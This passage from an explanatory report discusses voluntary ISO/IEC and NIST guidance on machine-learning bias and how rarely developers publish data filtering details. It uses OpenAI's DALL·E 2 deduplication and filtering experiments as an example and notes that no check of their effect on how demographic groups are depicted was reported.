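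International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) describes ways to treat bias throughout the life of systems that sort items into categories or predict numbers, so it does not directly address chatbots or image generators. Its official summary does not mention testing for bias caused by the treatment. Special Publication 1270 (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, is guidance on identifying and managing bias and does not require anyone to run such a test.

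### What laboratories publish

Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers rarely publish even their filtering programs. Outsiders can therefore seldom tell whether anyone checked an edit for side effects. OpenAI's account of DALL·E 2 is unusually detailed because it describes a comparison model trained on unfiltered data, counts of what the filters removed, a correction and a retest.

The same account describes a much larger edit. To stop the model from copying its training pictures, OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. The filters had removed about 5%. OpenAI again trained one model with the edit and one without. People slightly preferred the pictures from the model trained without duplicates, and a search using 50,000 prompts found no copied pictures. But OpenAI does not report whether the two models differed in how they depicted women, men or any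 other group. Removing duplicates could easily change the balance between groups in the data if pictures of some groups are copied online more often than pictures of others.
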